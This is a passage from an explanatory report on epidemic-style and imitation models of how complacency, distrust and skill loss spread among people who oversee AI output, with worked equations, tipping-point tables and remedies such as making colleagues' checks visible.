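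The number of distrustful people, which the SIS model tracks, can still change. Suppose we count anyone whose trust is below 0.5 as distrustful. In a team with trust of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, averaging eventually brings everyone to 0.43, so the number of distrustful people rises from one to three. In a team with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, everyone ends at 0.7 and nobody is distrustful. An analyst would see an epidemic in the first team and a recovery in the second, although both follow the same rule.

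The mean can shift if some opinions carry more weight. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that people in the DeGroot model are influential when influential people listen to them. Suppose a supervisor has two staff. Each staff member gives half of the weight to the supervisor's opinion and half to their own. The supervisor gives half to their own opinion and a quarter to each staff member's. In the long run, the supervisor's first opinion counts for half of the consensus and each staff member's for a quarter. If the supervisor starts at 0.9 and the staff at 0.6 and 0.3, all three end at about 0.68. If the supervisor starts at 0.3 and the staff at 0.9 and 0.6, they end at about 0.53.

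Biswas found that the influence of well-connected people depended on what they passed on. When people learned from the results their contacts had got from the AI, starting the best-connected people with very high trust barely changed the final average trust, which was 0.516, compared with 0.513 otherwise. When people adopted their contacts' beliefs instead, average trust ended at 0.549 if the best-connected people began with high trust, 0.530 if they were typical, and 0.455 if they began with low trust. Starting them with low trust also reduced overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272. A senior engineer who circulates a log of an agent's faults should therefore bias a team less than one who only tells everyone not to trust the agent.

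This kind of averaging ends in agreement, which a real team may never reach. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in AI used by governments, and in its model each person keeps moving back towards their initial view. Differences then persist, and the level at which trust settles depends on those initial views, contrary to prediction 6.

### When others' unchecked use is attractive

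Complacency behaved differently from trust once Biswas added social proof. This raised the value of accepting an answer unchecked by s × π, where s is the strength of social proof and π is the share of a person's contacts who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous step.

For the engineer in the earlier example, accepting an answer unchecked was worth 0.70, and the chance of checking was 38%. If s is 0.3 and half of their colleagues accept answers unchecked, accepting one is worth 0.85 and the engineer's chance of checking falls to 13%. If s is 0.6 and all of their colleagues do so, the chance falls to 0.2%, even though the engineer's belief about the AI is unchanged in both cases.

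In the simulation with hard tasks and a poor AI, raising s from 0 to 0.6 reduced the share of decisions in which people checked the answer from 0.29 to 0.002. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Most of the drop in checking had occurred by s = 0.3, where the share was 0.04. Networks with a few very well-connected people gave the same results as random networks.

### The condition for a tipping point

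A simplified version of the model shows when social proof could make a population tip suddenly. People now have only two options, to use the AI unchecked or to be careful. Let u be the share who use it unchecked and let c be the advantage of being careful before social proof. The population is at rest when u equals the probability of choosing unchecked use:

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Solving for c gives

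c = su − (1/θ) ln(u / (1 − u))

For each share u, this is the one value of c that would keep the population there. If c always falls as u rises, every value of c has a single resting state. There can be three only if c rises over part of the range. Its slope is

s − 1 / (θu(1 − u))

which is positive only where u(1 − u) is greater than 1/(θs). Since u(1 − u) is never more than ¼, three resting states require θs > 4.

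With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and the condition holds. The slope is zero at

u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/6))

or about 0.21 and 0.79. Putting these shares into the equation for c gives 0.26 and 0.34. Three resting states therefore exist only if the advantage of care is between about 0.26 and 0.34:

| Advantage of care, c | Low resting state | Tipping point | High resting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none | 96% |
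| 0.27 | 12% | 34% | 95% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 66% | 88% |
| 0.35 | 4% | none | none |

Suppose a department with c = 0.30 has 7% of its people using the AI unchecked. A rush of deadlines makes it harder to find time for checking and reduces c to 0.25, and unchecked use climbs to 96%. When the deadlines pass and c returns to 0.30, unchecked use falls only to 93%. The department would have to raise c above 0.34 to recover.

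This version also contradicts prediction 3, that a second contact never adds more risk than the first. For someone with ten colleagues and c = 0.30, the chance of unchecked use is 5% if no colleagues use the AI unchecked, 8% if one does, 14% if two do and 23% if three do. Each additional colleague raises the chance by more than the one before until half of them use the AI unchecked, so the model is a smoothed version of the threshold models of complex contagion.

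The full simulation had no tipping point. Checking declined smoothly as s rose, and populations that began with high trust ended at the same level as those that began with low trust, even when θ was 30. Biswas attributes this to chance, to differences between people, and to changes in the advantage of care as people learn. An advantage of 0.3 is also large on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. For the engineer in the earlier example, checking was worth 0.04 less than not checking. With that value and s = 0.6, the simplified model has only one resting state, in which almost everyone uses the AI's answers without checking them.

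Prediction 6 therefore holds in the full simulation, since the starting level makes no difference, but not in the simplified version inside the tipping range. Prediction 2 still fails despite the smooth decline, because the SIS model has a threshold below which complacency disappears, and here much of it remains even when social proof is zero. Biswas expects real collapses to be gradual too, so a manager who looks only for a sudden drop in checking could miss one.

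### Whether people feel this pull

In several experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm if others did. In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024), 254 participants could base their pay on their own share-price forecasts or on an algorithm's. Of those told that few earlier participants had used the algorithm, 52% chose it, compared with 65% of those told that many had. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports a similar pattern among Microsoft's engineers.

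Fear of regret may be part of the reason. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked participants to imagine being a new analyst whose report had disappointed a client. They expressed more regret when the analyst had used an AI tool instead of asking a senior colleague, but the difference was smaller if using AI was normal at the firm. A reviewer who skips a check might likewise expect to feel less regret about a missed fault if everyone else skips it.

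But using an AI is different from using it unchecked, and colleagues may influence the two differently. In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people could pay for an imperfect algorithm's help with mazes. More people adopted it when they were told about others' use than when they were told about its accuracy. Learning about others' use also made adopters more engaged in the task and better at it. This is evidence against assuming that every colleague who uses an AI leads others to check less.

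The closest evidence on checking comes from research on news. Columbia Business School describes eight experiments by Gita Johar, Rachel Meng and Youjung Jun, in which people flagged 35% fewer statements for fact-checking when they thought they were in a group. In one experiment, half of the participants saw the usernames of 102 other people who were supposedly online. Being in a group seemed to affect people's willingness to check claims but not their belief in them, so checking can fall without trust rising. But the participants reacted to the presence of others and did not see anyone skip a check, so in the SISa model this effect belongs in the spontaneous rate, a, along with social loafing.

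Students also report less checking in teams. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, surveyed 96 students after three individual and three team assignments. "Did not verify" made up 7.4% of answers about checking AI output for individual work and 32.6% for teamwork. Part of the increase probably came from students who had no output to check, since the share who didn't use AI rose from 13% to 34%, and the first team assignment involved no coding. The survey did not record whether students knew how carefully their teammates checked, so it cannot show whether they copied their teammates or made less effort because they were in a group.

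### Making checks visible

Biswas tested three remedies on a population with hard tasks, a poor AI and social proof of 0.3:

| Remedy | Share of decisions checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Making colleagues' checks visible | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Reducing social proof by 40% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Reducing the cost of checking by 75% | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Making checks easier helps least because it doesn't offset the influence of colleagues. On a task of typical difficulty in this setting, this remedy reduces the effort of a check from 0.15 to about 0.04. If all of the engineer's colleagues accept answers unchecked, social proof adds 0.30 to the value of doing the same, so the easier check raises the engineer's chance of checking only from 3% to 9%.

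When people can see their colleagues' checks, care spreads in the same way as carelessness did. Each contact who checks makes checking more attractive, so vigilant people help others to recover. This contradicts prediction 4, that recovery doesn't depend on colleagues. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, assume something similar in a model of misinformation, where people have more reason to verify what they read if others do too.

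However, the comparison between remedies is uneven, because Biswas set the pull of visible checking at 1.0, more than three times the pull of visible unchecked use. Weaker settings gave only a partial recovery, and nobody has measured either pull in overseers. Timing may also matter, because the remedy only works if there are some checks to see. If only 4% of an engineer's colleagues check, seeing them adds just 0.04 to the value of checking, even with a pull of 1.0. A company might therefore do better to display checks before they become rare.

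Seeing a colleague check could even make people check less in a team that shares responsibility for the same outputs. The simulation doesn't include this effect, because each simulated person has their own task and a colleague's check never makes theirs unnecessary. In the experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who saw that an earlier checker made almost no errors began to check less. An interface that shows "Maya has read the tests" beside a change might lead Tom to skip reading them. It would be safer to show Tom that Maya reads the tests on changes that only she reviews.

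Showing overseers what their colleagues conclude, as well as whether they checked, might reduce complacency but, as another side effect, increase unwarranted distrust of the AI. In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people used an AI to judge whether film reviews were positive. When they always saw another person's judgement beside the AI's, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

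### When people copy success

Easy checking matters far more in the model in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which defines trust as reduced monitoring. Users copy whichever users do best, while developers decide whether to make their AI safe. Some users always adopt the AI without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every time, or check less often after a run of good or bad experiences.

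Suppose a safe AI is worth 4 to a user in each round and checking it deducts 0.5, so a user who always checks gets 3.5 and one who never checks gets 4. Users copy the more successful habit, so checking declines while the AI is safe. Developers can then save money by making it unsafe, and users who don't check lose out. In one simulation with this deduction, checking and safety rose and fell in cycles. With a deduction of 1, users eventually abandoned the AI and developers stopped making it safe.

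In the long run, users in the model either reject unsafe AI, widely adopt unsafe AI, or widely adopt safe AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that wide adoption of safe AI requires penalties greater than the cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. In one simulation, very easy checking was enough even though the penalty was small.

The two models give different results for easy checking partly because Biswas keeps the AI's quality fixed, so checks protect only the person who makes them. In *Trust or Check?*, checks also give developers a reason to keep the AI safe. Fixed quality is probably the better assumption for a single team using another company's AI, since the developer may never learn how carefully the team checks.

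Biswas's simulated people copy whatever is common among their contacts, and making checking easier does little to change that. In *Trust or Check?* they copy whatever works best, so easier checking directly makes vigilant users more worth copying. An overseer can see from the approval queue how quickly colleagues approve changes, but would have to find out whose approvals later caused faults to know which colleagues are the most successful and copy them.

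## Epidemic models of dependence on AI

In Biswas's simulation, people who had stopped checking could start again at any time and were as good at it as before. In several recent models, people can instead lose the ability to work without AI. A population can then stay dependent after the original reason for using AI has gone, which cannot happen in the SIS model. The recent models describe large populations that choose freely whether to use AI, and nobody has fitted them to data on oversight.

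### Three states instead of two

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemic modelling to the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. It classes people as uncoupled, coupled or persistently dependent. According to Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026), uncoupled people don't use the models regularly, coupled people do but could stop, and dependent people have lost the skill that the AI replaced. An engineer who lets an agent write tests is coupled while they can still write the tests themselves, and becomes dependent when they no longer can.

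Solé and colleagues find that tipping points can arise when social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement combine. An example with two states shows how reinforcement can do this. Suppose dependence spreads through a department at β = 0.15 a week. While fewer than half of the staff are dependent, the others have time to help them relearn the work, and γ is 0.2. Once half or more are dependent, this help stops and γ falls to 0.05. R0 is therefore 0.75 when fewer than half are dependent and 3 otherwise. Dependence dies out if 40% of the department start out dependent, but rises to 67% if 60% do. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* shows that, as with reinforcement within small groups, the jump appears only if the reinforcement is strong enough.

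Solé and colleagues use "cognitive immunization" for measures, short of banning AI, that reduce transmission or make dependence easier to reverse. Their examples, as listed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *新研究将大语言模型视为“认知病毒”，持续动脑方可“抵御感染”* (2026), include solving problems independently, verifying information, discussing it critically and taking deliberate breaks from AI. In the example department, dependence could not last if enough people kept teaching the work that γ stayed above 0.15.

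### When AI use weakens human support

Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* gives equations for a similar process. The model concerns people who turn to AI for advice and reassurance, and divides them into casual users, dependent users and people who rely mainly on other people. It also tracks "relational capital", a measure from 0 to 1 of how available, trusted and satisfying human support is.

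Let u be the share of casual users, v the share of dependent users, h = 1 − u − v the share who rely on people, and S the strength of human support. With the rates in Wang's main example, the equations are

du/dt = β(u + v)h − (0.33 + 0.15)u

dv/dt = 0.33u − γv

dS/dt = h(1 − S) − (v + 0.5u)S

Casual users become dependent at a rate of 0.33 and give up AI at a rate of 0.15. People who rely on each other rebuild human support, while dependent users erode it and casual users erode it half as fast. Support in turn changes the rates of transmission and recovery:

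β = 0.2465 + 0.60(1 − S)

γ = 0.05 + 0.45S

When support is weak, people take up AI faster and dependent users recover more slowly. With full support, casual use lasts 2.07 time units on average, 69% of casual users become dependent, and dependence lasts 2 units. The average user therefore spends 2.07 + 0.69 × 2 = 3.45 units in contact with others as a user, and recruits 3.45 × 0.2465 = 0.85 new users. This number plays the part of R0, and it rises steeply as support weakens:

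| Human support, S | Transmission rate, β | Average length of dependence | New users per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.83 | 0.35 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.29 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 20 | 13.4 |

AI use therefore dies out if it starts with a few users in a population with strong human support. But Wang found a second stable state at the same settings, which he calls a trap, with 26% casual users, 48% dependent users and support of 0.29. An unstable state lies between the two, with 12% casual users, 9% dependent users and support of 0.83. The sudden arrival of a very persuasive AI, or a local collapse of human support, could push a population past this boundary and into the trap.

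The third state alone does not cause the trap. If S stayed constant, the model would have one threshold and one lasting level above it, so prediction 6, that the long-run level does not depend on the starting level, would still hold. Prediction 6 fails because AI use lowers S, which makes further use more likely. Prediction 5, that recovery leaves no memory, also fails, but only at the level of the population. Someone who gives up AI faces the same risk as someone who never used it, but both face a higher risk than before because there is less human support.

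Bringing R0 below 1 is not enough to escape the trap, since R0 with full support is already 0.85. With the other rates unchanged, the trap disappears when R0 with full support falls below about 0.69, which requires cutting the basic transmission rate from 0.2465 to about 0.20. Wang also proves that every population recovers, whatever its starting point, if each user would recruit fewer than one other even with no human support. This condition is much stricter, since in the example it requires β at S = 0 to fall from 0.85 to 0.06.

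Contact between groups can also start the process. Wang simulated 30 groups in which each user would recruit an average of only 0.85 new users if the groups were isolated. Contact between the groups raised that average to 1.13, and a few users in one group eventually led to high dependence in all 30.

In an oversight team, S could stand for the availability of experienced colleagues. If engineers ask the AI to explain unfamiliar code instead of asking the person who wrote it, that person may stop keeping up with the code, which gives the next engineer more reason to ask the AI. Wang's rates are illustrative, so the example does not show how much a team could use AI before this became a problem.

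### Why it is hard to go back alone

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), the memory is in each person's skill. People work either with AI or without it. Work without AI is worth the person's skill, between 0 and 1, and work with AI is worth a fixed benefit, b. From time to time people compare their results with those of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, they copy the peer with a probability of

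0.5 + 0.4 × (peer's result − own result)

Lambiotte suggests a week as an example of the interval between these comparisons. With that interval, skill in the main example grows towards 1 at a rate of 0.2 a week without AI and shrinks towards 0 at the same rate with AI. A person with no skill who stops using AI has a skill of 1 − e^(−0.2t) after t weeks.

When everyone is an expert, their work is worth 1, so a lone AI user attracts more people than they lose only if b is above 1. Without skill erosion, the population would give up AI as soon as b fell below 1, but with erosion it does so only when b falls below about 0.32.

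The reason is that someone who gives up AI after long use is a poor advertisement for doing so. Their peers see the work of a beginner, and the returner sees that everyone else is doing better. With b = 0.6, the model gives these results for a person who returns alone:

| Weeks since returning | Skill | Chance that an AI user who observes them copies them | Chance that they copy an AI user they observe | Chance that they are still working without AI |
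|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 39% | 61% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 51% | 49% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 61% | 39% | 0.6% |

After five weeks the returner's work is better than the AI's, but 95% of returners have already gone back to AI.

Lambiotte derives the condition for return much as epidemiologists derive R0. Each returner has to persuade more than one AI user, on average, before going back. If s is a returner's average skill over the time they hold out, the number they persuade is

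[1 + 0.8(s − b)] / [1 + 0.8(b − s)]

This is greater than 1 only if s is greater than b. At b = 0.6, returners have an average skill of 0.26 and persuade 0.57 people each, so the return dies out. At b = 0.2, they hold out for longer, have an average skill of 0.36 and persuade 1.3 people each. The values of s and b are equal at 0.32.

Between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts and a population of AI users can each stay as they are, so prediction 6 fails. Prediction 5 also fails for individuals. At b = 0.6, someone who has recently returned from using AI and has no skill has a 74% chance of copying an AI user they observe, compared with 34% for an expert, so someone who has lapsed before is much more likely to lapse than someone who has not.

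The speed of relearning determines whether a population can return from dependence on AI. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold below which they return rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI use worth 0.4 would no longer keep them dependent. Faster forgetting changes neither threshold, but it makes a population tip more easily. At b = 0.6, the tipping point is 71% AI users if skills fade at 0.1 a week and 48% if they fade at 0.4.

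A temporary advantage can also have a permanent effect. In a version of the model where people made 2% of their decisions at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised the benefit b from 0.6 to 1.2. Every simulated population returned to low AI use after 15 weeks of the higher benefit, but none did after 17 weeks. A four-month discount or a long run of deadlines could have this effect. When skills faded at a quarter of the original speed, the benefit had to stay high for about 37 weeks to have a permanent effect.

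The random choices resemble the spontaneous rate, a, because they let people change without copying anyone. They make both kinds of change easier and so narrow the range in which history matters, from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

### Who still has the skill

Whether a population goes back to working without AI depends on who has the skill, not just on the average skill. Suppose a department of 1,000 has 700 AI users and b is 0.6. Of the 1,000 people, 600 are experts and the rest have no skill. If all 300 non-users are experts, along with 300 of the AI users, Lambiotte's results imply that the department will give up AI. If only 120 of the non-users are experts, along with 480 of the AI users, the results imply that everyone will end up using AI. AI users copy what they see, and in the second case most of the people they see working without AI do it badly.

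A month earlier, *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) had presented a closely related model. Lambiotte worked independently of it, but the two models share several results. Frigerio and colleagues also include crowding, which makes AI-assisted work less valuable as more people produce similar work. They first treated everyone as having the average skill. With expert work again worth 1, the population switched to AI when AI's benefit rose above 0.92 and switched back when it fell below 0.33.

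When each person in the model had their own skill level, and skills adapted about as fast as people changed how they worked, these thresholds moved to 0.96 and 0.79. Lock-in weakened because people who worked without AI stayed skilled while average skill fell, so they remained worth copying. Lock-in disappeared when skills adapted about 2.8 times as fast as people changed how they worked.

A drawback is that the population can divide into experts and people who can do little without AI. The gap between them depends on how long people keep to one way of working and how fast unused skill fades. If people keep to one way of working for about ten weeks and an unused skill halves in seven, the gap is half the full range of skill. Two departments could therefore have the same average skill even if everyone in one is moderately skilled and the other depends on a few experts. If those experts all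 work the day shift, nobody on the night shift may be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

Crowding probably matters less to overseers than to writers or designers, because nobody rewards a code review for being original. Reviewers who all rely on the same AI may miss the same faults, which makes their reviews less valuable as a group. But this would discourage AI use only if the reviewers found out about the missed faults.

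### The case for and against the viral analogy

Solé and colleagues compare AI use to a virus because people learn it from each other and can become less able to stop. IT之家 reports that they also argue that AI is a more active tool than earlier aids to thought such as writing. Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) similarly contrasts AI with writing, mathematical notation and search engines, which it describes as leaving people's underlying reasoning skills intact. News Millenium's *Científicos modelan los LLM como un “virus cognitivo”* (2026) points out that the virus analogy does not assume that using AI is harmful in itself.

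One objection is that the analogy is too broad. People also learn about new programming languages and recipes from each other, so showing that AI use spreads through contact would not show that AI use causes dependence. Showing dependence requires evidence that people lose skills and then struggle to stop using AI.

AI use also differs from a disease in that people can take it up because it is useful. In Lambiotte's main example, AI can spread from a few users through a population of experts only if it is worth more than the experts' own work. AI can also reach people without any contact between them, for example when an employer buys it for everyone on the same day. An epidemic model would have to include a rate of spontaneous adoption to account for this.

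The word "immunization" may also mislead managers, because it suggests that the people who use AI least are the healthiest. A reviewer who refuses a reliable automated security scan may miss more faults than a colleague who uses it.

The epidemic analogy is most useful for explaining why it can be harder to stop using AI than to start. This effect comes from reinforcement or lost skill, which the plain SIS model doesn't include. Lambiotte gets the same effect by modeling imitation and practice, without treating AI use as an infection.

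### From voluntary users to overseers

Dependence is different from complacency. An engineer who can no longer write a sorting function may still check every AI-written one carefully. If the engineer has also lost the ability to recognise a faulty one, those checks will catch fewer faults, even with full attention. The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists could reflect lost skill or complacency. To apply the skill models to oversight, a company would need to measure how well people find faults by themselves and how often they check.

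Lambiotte's main model assumes that skill makes no difference to AI-assisted work, but an overseer's skill is also useful while they work with AI. When Lambiotte let skill improve AI-assisted work, the outcome depended less on history. In a version with some crowding and random choice, both outcomes were possible over a range of benefits 0.24 wide. The range shrank to 0.14 when full skill added 0.2 to the value of AI-assisted work, and to 0.05 when it added 0.4. Lock-in should therefore be weaker in teams where expertise visibly improves the work done with AI.

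If a reviewer who accepts the AI's own assessment finishes 40 changes a week and a careful one finishes 20, the first will look more successful until faults appear in the accepted changes. The benefit of relying on AI could then seem to exceed 1, and even experts would stop using their own judgement.

In the model, a manager can also free a team from lock-in by having everyone temporarily stop using AI together. A person who stops alone fails at b = 0.6 because everyone else still uses AI. If the whole team worked without AI for eight weeks, everyone's skill would reach about 0.8, and nobody would look bad by comparison. Anyone who then went back to AI would get worse results than their colleagues, so the team could keep working without it even though AI's benefit had not changed.

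Rotating overseers through periods without AI could prevent the loss of skill. If they spend one week in five without AI, and skill fades as fast as it grows, their average skill settles at 20%. If it fades at a quarter of that speed, the average is about 50%. A short weekly practice session may therefore be too little for skills that fade quickly.

Small teams would behave less predictably than the thousands of people in Lambiotte's simulations. People copy a peer half of the time even when the two have equal results, so chance alone could soon lead a team of six to work entirely with AI or entirely without it.

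None of these models includes distrust, but they suggest that distrust may not end dependence. Suppose a series of errors leads a department to value AI at 0.4 instead of 0.6. This is still above 0.32, so in Lambiotte's main example a department that had lost its skills would keep using AI. Its overseers could then distrust AI and still depend on it, and the share of outputs they rejected would measure only their distrust.

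Lambiotte recommends measuring both how fast people lose skill and how fast they relearn it. A company could have reviewers look for planted faults without AI before they start using it, after three months of use, and at intervals during a later period without it. The first two tests would show how much skill they had lost, and the later ones would show how quickly they regained it. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether a dependent team can become independent again.
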